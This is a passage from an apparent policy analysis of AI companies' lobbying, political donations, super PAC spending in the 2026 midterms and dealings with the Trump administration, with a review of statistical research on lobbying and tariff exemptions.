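The companies' conduct explains more of the difference in treatment. Hegseth's contract rule applied to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which refused it, and signed a company that accepted. That alone would have been an ordinary dispute over contract terms. But the government also banned Anthropic's products at unrelated agencies and threatened its private customers, and officials justified this largely by citing the company's attitude and politics. Lin's finding of retaliation is convincing for these wider measures, even if the D.C. Circuit is right about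 the Pentagon's own systems.

Anthropic's usefulness to the government seems to have limited its punishment but not prevented it. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" three days before ordering the designation. Agencies became open to working with Anthropic again in April, once it had a model they could not easily get elsewhere. Lin's injunction also helped by lifting the ban for civilian agencies less than two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos.

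A public challenge to the president's authority may therefore matter more than past support for him, but the evidence comes mainly from one company. There is no recorded case of a company on good terms with Trump refusing the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause, or of a public critic accepting it, so the effects of loyalty and conduct are hard to separate. Musk's quarrel with Trump is an imperfect substitute because it was about government spending and did not involve refusing a military demand.

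Further cases may be slow to appear, because a company that gives in quietly leaves no court record. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 people who work on AI told her that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Such fear also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company signed a voluntary agreement because it wanted the terms or because it feared the consequences of refusing.

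## Lobbying spending, donations and election money

In his leaked memo, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company was out of favor partly because it had not supported Trump. Public filings allow a partial check on such claims. They record what companies spend on lobbyists and who funds election campaigns, but they do not cover the calls and dinners at which executives reportedly influenced the May draft and the accord.

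### What companies must disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company that employs lobbyists must file a report with Congress every quarter. The report lists the company's total lobbying spending, the issues and bills its lobbyists worked on, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The company doesn't have to identify the officials they met, explain what they asked for or divide the spending between issues.

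OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists a single total of $890,000 for lobbying. Companies round these totals to the nearest $10,000 and choose one of three accounting methods. Two of the methods use definitions from tax law, which can include lobbying of state governments, so companies' totals are not always comparable.

The Act defines a lobbyist narrowly, as a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. Chief executives rarely qualify. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, spends $300,000 on its own lobbyists in a quarter and $100,000 on an outside firm, and its chief executive phones the president to object to a draft order. Larkspur reports $400,000 and lists AI policy among its issues, but nobody has to report the call. The outside firm separately reports its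 $100,000 as income.

Outsiders depend on leaks to learn about calls between company executives and the president, unless the president mentions them himself. Trump cited a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia among his reasons for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The Trump White House does not publish its visitor logs, and the public can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office.

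The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers separate rules for election money. A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors and list what it spends for or against each candidate. Many nonprofits can spend on elections without naming their donors, and if one gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing may show only the nonprofit's name.

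Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political spending, found in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups it calls "dark money" ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The total includes money from donors with opposing goals.

### Federal lobbying since 2024

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia have sharply increased their lobbying spending since 2024, from a low base. OpenAI reported spending about $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic about $720,000. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent almost five times its 2024 total.

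| Company | Latest figure | Earlier spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million, first half of 2026 | About $720,000 in all of 2024 |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million, first half of 2026 | About $1.76 million in all of 2024 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million, second quarter of 2026 | $80,000 in the third quarter of 2024 |
| Meta | $5.9 million, third quarter of 2026 | About $24 million in all of 2024 |
| Google | About $6.5 million, first half of 2026 | Similar in previous years |
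| Microsoft | About $5 million, first half of 2026 | Similar in previous years |

The half-year figures come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta's latest quarterly figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Meta spent more than any other large technology company that quarter, but its total was close to its 2024 quarterly average. Amazon reported spending more than $17 million in 2024, and SpaceX, which later bought xAI, about $3 million.

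After the government restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China in April 2025, the company's lobbying spending rose from $620,000 in the second quarter of that year to $1.9 million in the third, Transformer reported. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to $1.25 million, less than Anthropic spent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI told Congress they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement. These headings cover almost every dispute the companies had with the government in 2026. A lobbyist who reports work on cybersecurity could have been asking for a shorter review of new models or a stricter one. Lawmakers had also introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, so much of the lobbying money was probably unrelated to executive orders.

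Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) found that Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together used 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Public Citizen and Issue One both campaign against corporate influence, but they took their counts from official filings.

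The trend continued after the summer. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Stan's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count some payments twice. The direction is clear in both series, but comparing one quarter from POGO with the next from Stan would produce a false jump or fall.

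More lobbying did not bring Anthropic better treatment. In early 2026 it spent $1.6 million on lobbying, its most in any quarter to that date, while OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government that same quarter. Anthropic may well have spent more because it was in trouble, as Nvidia probably did in 2025. Simply comparing spending with outcomes can therefore make lobbying look useless, or even harmful, when it is limiting the damage.

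### Gifts to the inauguration, the ballroom and the president's super PAC

Companies and executives can also give money to causes that matter to the president personally. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to the committee that organized Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Microsoft announced that it would give the same amount, and Sam Altman gave $1 million of his own money. An inaugural committee must report its larger donors to the FEC, but the law doesn't limit how much they can give.

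Donations for the White House ballroom, which Trump is building in place of the East Wing, are much harder to trace. He has said private donors will pay for it. Their money goes through a nonprofit, the Trust for the National Mall, which doesn't have to publish what each donor gave. In October 2025 the White House published a list of donors that included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but it didn't include amounts. Nvidia wasn't on the list but later said it had contributed.

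The amount YouTube paid toward the White House ballroom is public because it appears in a court settlement. Trump had sued YouTube, which Google owns, for suspending his account after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. YouTube settled in September 2025 for $24.5 million, of which $22 million went toward the ballroom. Meta had settled a similar suit in January 2025 for $25 million, most of it for Trump's presidential library. Neither payment counts as lobbying or as a campaign donation. Critics called the settlements tribute because courts had been skeptical of Trump's claims. But companies often pay to end lawsuits they expect to win, and the filings can't show which motive was stronger.

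OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the US president's super PAC, in September 2025. This was the largest known gift to the group from a leader of an AI laboratory, and about a quarter of what it raised in the second half of that year. OpenAI treats the donation as personal. Brockman told WIRED that he gave it to support the company's mission to benefit humanity.

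Elon Musk spent more than $280 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024. He gave MAGA Inc. another $5 million on 27 June 2025, about three weeks after his public break with the president, and may have been hedging. The donation complicates the comparison between xAI and Anthropic, because xAI won its Pentagon agreement less than three weeks later. Officials may not have known about the donation at the time, since it became public only at the end of July.

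No public record shows Anthropic giving to the inauguration, the ballroom or MAGA Inc., which supports the factual part of Amodei's complaint. But the lack of donations may not have caused the ban, because Anthropic was also the only one of these companies to publicly refuse the Pentagon's contract terms. Nearly every other large AI company gave something, so Anthropic can't easily be compared with another non-donor.

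### Sacks's investments and ethics waivers

Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave David Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the waivers, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold or begun to sell most of the holdings that could cause a conflict, and the rest were too small to affect his work.

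In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in AI-linked companies that his policies could help. His filings classed many of these companies as software or hardware businesses, although they marketed themselves as AI companies. The filings omitted the value of his remaining stakes.

Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and accused the newspaper of stringing together anecdotes that did not support its headline. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules, that ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI holdings to sell, and that government service had cost him money.

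The number of Sacks's investments is weak evidence of a serious conflict of interest, because a venture investor holds small stakes in hundreds of startups, and by 2025 most software startups could claim some tie to AI. But the White House asked the public to accept that his remaining stakes were small and did not disclose their value. Sacks could have ended much of the dispute by publishing that value.

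His convictions explain his position on the May draft better than his investments do. The 90-day review would have applied to only a few developers of frontier models. A typical startup in an investor's portfolio builds on other companies' models, so the review would have harmed it only indirectly, by delaying new ones. His objections to the June restrictions also suggest conviction. Still, as an investor in hundreds of AI startups, he has a financial reason as well as a principled one to want little regulation of any kind.

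Other officials also came from the industry. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Such careers could make officials more sympathetic to companies even if no payment appeared in a filing.

### The rival campaign groups

Leading the Future, the largest industry campaign network of the 2026 midterms, supported light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors included Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans. The network launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and ran separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

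Leading the Future copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake had spent heavily in 2024. The strategy is to raise a large fund, support friendly candidates in both parties and spend against a few opponents as a warning to others. If the strategy works, other lawmakers avoid the subject, and the group doesn't need to spend money against them.

Public First, the main rival network, wanted stronger safeguards and also worked in both parties. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million early in the year (Transformer, *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*) and a total of $40 million by November (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). Amodei gave $1 million himself.

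Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, so one can't simply add the $40 million to what Public First spent on candidates. But the condition may matter less than it seems, since a group that receives $40 million for other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance drew support from employees of AI companies and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helped lead Tomorrow Together. Gage, who runs a progressive technology institute, says these populists differ from Public First in worrying more about who controls AI than about catastrophic accidents.

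Meta concentrated on the states, where it faced the most legislation. By February 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million through several groups, including the American Technology Excellence Project, a California-only group, and separate groups for Texas Republicans and Illinois Democrats. Spending totals for House and Senate races exclude this money, so they understate how much the industry spent.

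Gage counted $72.3 million in spending on federal races by 6 November, with $44.4 million from groups favoring regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That was not true of federal races, but his case is stronger if one adds Meta's state spending, lobbying and the gifts to the president.

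Leading the Future also spent much more than the counts of candidate spending show. It had just over $20 million left after the election, so it had spent about $80 million of its original $100 million if all of that was cash, though some may have been pledges. Super PACs also pay for staff, polling, issue advertising and state campaigns. By comparison, outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, about 47 times the AI total, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

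### The New York primary

The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. Sledge, working from FEC records, put the combined figure a little lower, at $21.3 million, or two-fifths of the two networks' primary spending.

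Bores, the candidate Leading the Future most wanted to beat, finished second. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's $8 million did not keep an advocate of regulation from winning. The best argument for the spending is that Bores's defeat could still frighten legislators elsewhere, who would notice the attack ads more than Lasher's platform. Public First could answer that a legislator who writes a safety law can now expect millions of dollars in support.

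The industry became more cautious after the primary. As voters turned against data centers, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In October, even Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Results in November

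| Group | Races | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate; House seats in Montana and North Carolina | Its Republican candidate lost in all three |
| Leading the Future | Mostly safe House seats | Mostly won |
| Public First, Democrats | House seats in California, Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania | Won |
| Public First, Republicans | House seats in Alabama, Florida and Texas; Nebraska Senate | Lost the House seats, won in Nebraska |
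| Guardrails Alliance | Campaigned against five candidates | All five lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Campaigned against six Republicans | All six lost |

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan put the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in one tracker of FEC records. Just before the election, Rouhandeh (2026) reported in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Graham had received over three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate.

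Win rates are a misleading measure of a super PAC's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how super PACs raise their win rates by spending small sums on candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's wins in safe seats are equally weak evidence of its influence.

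The populist groups' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Both groups campaigned against Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their eleven defeated targets include him twice. Nine of the ten people defeated were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. That national swing can help explain every defeat except that of the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

Public First's results show the effect of party especially clearly. It supported candidates of both parties for the same reason and with money from the same network, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, while the industry's network, Leading the Future, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Leading the Future did well there because it had chosen a Democrat. Researchers would have to compare these candidates'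 margins with those of similar candidates who received no such money to find out what the money itself achieved.

Musk may have spent more on the midterms than all the AI groups combined. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, put his spending at nearly half a billion dollars and concluded that he got almost nothing for it. His interests extend far beyond AI, so this total can't be treated as spending against AI regulation.

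### Did AI decide votes?

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, found that AI was a newly prominent factor among the many behind the midterm result. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, was more skeptical. He judged that AI did not seem to decide people's votes, including those for Congress, except in certain local races and ballot measures, though he thought the result had made strong AI legislation much more likely.

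Others saw a larger effect. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats in important races. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

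These findings are compatible, because voters can care a great deal about data centers and still choose the party they would have chosen anyway. Most of the Republicans backed by Public First lost, which supports Hashim. If large numbers of people had voted on AI safety, that backing should have given those candidates some protection from the swing against their party. In the local measures, voters could decide the issue directly, without weighing it against prices or the war with Iran, and they went against data centers in 40 of 41 cases. But a vote against a data center is usually about land, water and electricity, so it is weak evidence of support for testing frontier models.

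### What the money explains about the stalled orders

The size of donations can't explain why Trump didn't sign the May draft on 21 May, because people on both sides had given or raised money for him. OpenAI supported the draft, and its president had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC eight months earlier. Sacks, who reportedly persuaded Trump not to sign, had hosted a 2024 fundraiser for him in San Francisco that brought in about $12 million.

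Donations did not protect Nvidia or OpenAI from restrictions. The government required a license for Nvidia's chip sales to China three months after the company donated to the inauguration. In June 2026, nine months after Brockman's donation, it asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Donations may still have helped these companies get meetings or better terms afterward, as Nvidia eventually did, but that would be a weaker kind of influence than a veto.

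Lobbying reports are too coarse to show whether lobbying influenced the orders, because a single quarterly total covers everything from the Mythos announcement in April 2026 to the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's lobbying spending fell by 15% that quarter, to $5.99 million, while Mark Zuckerberg was reportedly helping to stop the May draft. If he did help, he used personal access, which cost almost nothing and doesn't appear in any filing.

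The filings are better evidence of what companies want over several years than of how they view a particular order. They show the industry divided on regulation, with Anthropic funding one side and OpenAI's president funding the other, yet both companies reportedly supported the May draft. A donor to a campaign for light regulation can accept a voluntary 90-day review, especially if the likely alternative is a stricter state law.

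WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to examine companies' financial ties to the administration, including gifts to the ballroom. Subpoenas could produce the amount and date of each gift and the emails around it, which could show whether the donor asked for anything at the time.

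## What statistical studies say about lobbying, connections and executive orders

Lobbying reports and donation records show what companies spent, but not what the money achieved. To measure that, researchers compare many similar decisions and check whether companies that spent more, or gave to the right party, got better results. Presidents have signed far too few orders on AI for such a comparison, so the closest evidence comes from studies of executive orders on other subjects, lobbying in Washington generally, and the tariffs Trump imposed on Chinese goods in his first term.

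### Orders that presidents never signed

Scholars used to concentrate on signed orders, which they could find in the Federal Register. Mayer, in *The Importance of Studying Things That Don't Happen*, calls this selection bias, because not every proposal becomes an order. Counting only signed orders doesn't show how often a president abandoned a proposed order, or why.

The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige, in *By Executive Order* (2021), got around the problem by searching the archives of the Office of Management and Budget. He drew a random sample of 544 orders from the nearly 5,850 that presidents issued between 1937 and 2004, and separately found 237 drafts that they never issued. According to *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, a law professor's review of the book in Notice & Comment, departments and agencies, rather than White House staff, did most of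 the writing for about six in ten orders. The review also reports that the median order took 33 days, while the average was 76 days because a few orders took years.

Dissent within the bureaucracy stopped 37.1% of the unissued drafts, or about 88 of them, more than any other cause. Internal division is therefore a reasonable first guess about why an AI order stalled, but only a guess, since most of the drafts failed for other reasons. An official who objects to a draft may also be passing on the complaints of an industry that the agency deals with every day, and this would appear in an archive of memos as bureaucratic dissent.

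The June order took about as long as the median order. The national cyber director's office began meeting AI companies about it at the end of April, and Trump signed it on 2 June. The plan for an industry-funded regulator has taken much longer. The press described it in mid-July, and Trump had not signed an order by early December. But the slowest order in Rudalevige's sample took 1,646 days, about four and a half years, so a delay of several months doesn't prove that a plan has been abandoned.

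These numbers may not fit Trump's White House well. The sample ends in 2004, and the archive covers drafts that went through the usual clearance process, which the May draft reportedly skipped. Mayer wrote that Trump's neglect of process in his first term had produced "a White House paralyzed by infighting", with orders issued and then reissued. That is a scholar's judgment, not a measurement, but it suggests how skipping clearance could make late cancellations more likely. Without the early chance to object in writing that clearance provides, opponents of a draft have more reason to wait and take their objections straight to the president.

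Signing an order doesn't guarantee that agencies will carry it out either. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige 2025) studies whether agencies follow an order by issuing a final rule. That test works for orders that call for regulations, but it would miss most of the June order's instructions to agencies, because a voluntary framework requires no rule.

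### Why most lobbying campaigns fail

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of lobbying in Washington, found that money was a poor predictor of who won. It examined 98 randomly chosen issues on which people were lobbying the federal government. Random selection matters because famous lobbying fights are often famous for their dramatic outcomes. Baumgartner (2008) counts 214 "sides" across the 98 issues, a little over two per issue, in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, a set of lecture slides on the project.

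AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change* reports that the researchers followed the issues from 1999 through 2002. They recorded each group's members, budget, employees, hired lobbyists, and spending on lobbying and campaigns, then checked which groups got what they wanted. Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, so knowing how much money each side had would hardly have helped predict the results.

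Money may still have influence despite this result, because rich groups often face other rich groups, and existing policy may already suit whoever won the last fight. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, money does secure a place in the process, and the concerns of poor people seldom reach the congressional agenda. The study therefore shows that extra money rarely settles a dispute once it has begun, but it provides less evidence about which disputes begin.

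Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending the status quo was the greatest advantage in lobbying. In May 2026, the status quo was no formal federal review of frontier models. Sacks needed only to preserve it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and several senior officials needed a new policy. Other things being equal, the findings suggest that Sacks had the advantage, even if the other side had more money. They also help explain the August stall, when the companies that praised an industry-funded regulator were asking for change.

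But an executive order differs from most of what lobbyists work on because it needs only the president's signature, while a bill can fail in committee, in either chamber or by veto. This should make change easier and access to the president much more valuable. The resources that the researchers counted would not include a friend's phone call to the president.

### Donations and tariff exemptions

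The best statistical evidence that political alignment affects how the government treats companies comes from tariff exemptions. In 2018 the first Trump administration began taxing Chinese imports and let companies apply for exemptions for individual products. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided every application, with little outside oversight. Officials were supposed to consider whether the tariff would harm American interests, whether buyers could find a substitute outside China, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial strategy.

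Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether donations mattered as well. Companies and trade groups filed almost 53,000 applications for tariff exemptions. The study uses the 7,015 with complete data, all from publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries. Officials approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. For each company, the researchers added up what its political action committee gave to candidates of each party in the 2016 election cycle. These committees get their money from employees and other people connected with the company. The 2016 cycle was a sensible choice because the tariffs had not yet been announced, so companies could hardly have donated to escape them.

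The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates how the chance of approval changes with a company's donations when its size, profits, research spending, industry and type of product are held constant. They used a probit model, a type of regression that suits yes-or-no decisions because it keeps every estimated chance between 0 and 100%.

Suppose three manufacturers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have $7.3 billion in assets, roughly the study's figure for its companies. Alder's applications have the average chance of approval. The companies are alike except that Birch's committee gave about $44,000 more to Republicans than Alder's, and Cedar's gave about $13,000 more to Democrats than Alder's. For companies of this size, each gap is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely donations vary.

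| Company | Donations compared with Alder's | Chance of approval | Approvals per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Same | 14.6% | 146 |
| Birch | $44,000 more to Republicans | 18.5% | 185 |
| Cedar | $13,000 more to Democrats | 11.2% | 112 |

Birch's chance of approval rises by 3.94 percentage points and Cedar's falls by 3.40. Birch's chance is then about two-thirds higher than Cedar's, but officials would still reject more than four in five of Birch's applications. The donations are tiny compared with the $25 million that OpenAI's president and his wife gave to Trump's super PAC.

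Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials rewarded the administration's supporters and punished its opponents. The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most telling evidence, because a donation to a Democrat gives officials no facts that would justify turning down an application, whereas lobbying might legitimately help a company by giving them facts they lack. The result also held when the researchers left out Republican states and the industries that gave most to Republicans, and when they accounted for the number of people a company employed. The estimated benefit of lobbying was less reliable and lost statistical significance in several of these checks.

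The evidence for punishment is weaker than one would expect from the sample size. Only 2,114 of the applications came from companies that had donated. Of these, 1,610 came from companies that gave to both parties and 504 from companies that gave to just one, more often the Republicans. The estimated penalty therefore comes mostly from companies that gave to both parties, and the average company of this kind still benefited on balance.

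The study also reports that products on a list connected with China's industrial strategy were 67 percentage points less likely to win approval, and explains that officials virtually never approved them. That result is hard to believe, because the study's own table of averages shows such products making up 62% of the approved applications and 35% of the rejected ones. The explanation and the table can't both be right. But the estimates for donations hardly change when the model leaves this factor out, so the main finding probably doesn't depend on it.

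The researchers found no sign that donors to Trump's first inauguration won more exemptions, which is a reason to doubt that the $1 million gifts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia in 2025 bought much by themselves. But companies did better if they hired lobbyists who had worked in the Trump administration or later joined it.

Donations also made no difference in a separate program for steel and aluminum tariffs, where the researchers matched 14,671 requests to public companies. The Commerce Department ran that program, the public could comment on requests, and an inspector general monitored it. Fotak and colleagues credit this oversight. That may be the reason, but Commerce approved almost 89% of the requests, so most companies had little need of favors. If oversight was the reason, published criteria and an outside reviewer would make it harder for officials to favor friendly AI companies,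 but the framework that the White House kept private in August 2026 provides neither.

### Lobbying on the same tariffs

*Trade lobbying works (for big firms)* (2025) studied the same program but used all 52,746 requests, including those from private companies. Eldes, Lee and Osgood read thousands of lobbying reports to find the companies that had lobbied on these tariffs. Officials granted 12.9% of all requests, and lobbying on the tariffs raised a company's chance of approval by 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on which other factors the model included.

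The effect of lobbying differed greatly by company size. Lobbying added about 4 points for small companies, which could easily be chance, but 40 for large companies and 45 for very large ones. Very large companies that owned a subsidiary in China gained essentially nothing from lobbying. Eldes and colleagues think that officials wanted to protect the American economy while granting few exceptions, and that they treated lobbying as a sign of which companies the tariffs would really hurt.

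Eldes and colleagues also found no sign that lobbying worked better for companies that gave heavily to Republicans. This is compatible with the findings of Fotak and colleagues, who estimated whether donations directly changed a company's chances, not whether they made its lobbying more effective. Donations could help every application a little without improving the results of lobbying.

Neither study could assign companies to lobby or donate at random. A company with a lot to lose will lobby harder, and may also have a better case. Eldes and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing similar companies, and their estimate barely changed. However, officials may have known things about an application that the researchers could not see.

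A company's total lobbying spending includes a lot of work that has nothing to do with the decision under study. Fotak and colleagues used this total and found a modest effect of about 2 points for one standard deviation. Eldes and colleagues identified lobbying on the exact policy and found a much larger effect, though the two measures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's quarterly totals also include unrelated work.

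### What investors expected in the second term

Researchers have had less time to study Trump's second term. Much of the early work uses share prices, which reflect what investors expected the government to do rather than what it did.

*The Market Value of Political Alignment* (Hafeez, Tosun and Eshraghi, 2026) examines share prices after the Securities and Exchange Commission changed who could open a formal investigation. Until 10 March 2025, the agency's enforcement director could do so. After that, staff needed approval from the three commissioners, two of whom were Republican appointees. The study sorted 766 large and medium-sized companies by their chief executives' political donations. Over the next three days, shares in the Republican-leaning companies rose about 0.7% relative to the market, a gain of about $139 million for a company of average size.

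The reaction was stronger at companies with a higher predicted risk of financial misconduct, as one would expect if investors were hoping for leniency. Hafeez and colleagues found no penalty for Democratic-leaning companies over the three days, but those companies' shares fell by a statistically significant amount over ten days. The change affected every company on the same date, during a turbulent month for trade policy, so other news could explain part of the gap. The researchers got similar results when they left out the industries most exposed to the trade disputes.

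The 2024 election itself produced a larger gap. Koch and Schiereck, in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, report that in the days after the vote, companies with Republican-leaning chief executives earned returns 3.5 percentage points higher than those with Democratic-leaning ones. Unlike Hafeez and colleagues, they found a significant penalty for supporting Democrats. Some of this may reflect differences between industries rather than favoritism. An oil executive is more likely than a solar executive to give to Republicans, and investors would expect oil companies to gain from almost any Republican president.

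Evidence about actual decisions in the second term is mostly anecdotal. *Trump grants tariff breaks to 'politically connected' companies, Senate Democrats say* (Aspan, 2026) reports the senators' accusation that the administration gave tariff relief to big companies whose chief executives courted the president. Apple, whose chief executive Tim Cook courted him in person, escaped the worst of the tariffs on its products. But Apple is also one of the country's largest companies, and Eldes and colleagues found that size helped even in the first term.

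Public Citizen's tally of dropped cases has a similar weakness. According to 404 Media's *Trump Has Dropped a Third of All Government Investigations Into Big Tech*, the group found that the administration had dropped a third of the pending enforcement actions against tech companies, which had together spent $1.2 billion on politics since 2024. Showing that the spending mattered would require knowing how often the administration dropped cases against companies that spent nothing. The administration had also withdrawn or halted actions against more than a hundred companies outside the tech industry.

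Donation records can also mislead because companies time their giving. *The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) found that companies temporarily stop visible donations when public attention to an issue rises, and resume once it fades. A researcher who looked only at the months of a controversy could mistake a supporter that had paused its donations for a neutral company.

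### Interviews about capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues published an early study of industry influence on AI policy in 2024, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked 17 policy experts what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research.

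Seventeen interviews can show how influence might work, but not how often it succeeds, and these took place before Trump's second term. Still, a later event supports the experts' emphasis on the agenda. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft of the September accord, and whoever writes the first draft decides what the others argue about. Their emphasis also fits the Cato review's point that money secures a place in the process more reliably than the desired outcome.

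Companies' written comments on government plans could also provide evidence of influence. The administration received more than 10,000 comments before it published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, and a researcher could count how many of each company's requests appear in the plan. A high count would be weak evidence, because officials who already opposed regulation would probably have written much of the same plan if no company had commented. A better test would be whether the plan adopted requests that went against the administration's known views, especially if rival companies had asked for the opposite.

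### How far the findings apply to AI orders

The tariff studies are persuasive because the government made thousands of similar decisions, whereas an executive order on AI is a single decision about a whole industry.

| | Tariff exemption | Executive order on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | More than 50,000 | A handful |
| Who decides | Trade officials | The president |
| Who is affected | Importers of one product | Every frontier developer, some more than others |
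| Criteria | Published | None for whether to sign |
| Companies' positions | The applicant wants approval, and few others object | Leading companies disagree |

The disagreement among AI companies matters most, because a finding that donors get better treatment can't predict whether an order will be issued when there are major donors on both sides. Approving Birch's tariff application might lead a domestic producer to complain, but it would have little effect on most of the economy. In May 2026, by contrast, no AI order could please OpenAI, Meta and Sacks equally.

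Research on an older form of tariff relief deals more directly with conflict between companies. Congress used to suspend individual tariffs through bills that could pass only if nobody objected. *Protection for Free* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) studied these bills from 1999 to 2006 and found that a suspension was less likely to succeed when more competing companies opposed it. This held after controlling for lobbying spending, so opposition mattered even when companies spent little on it.

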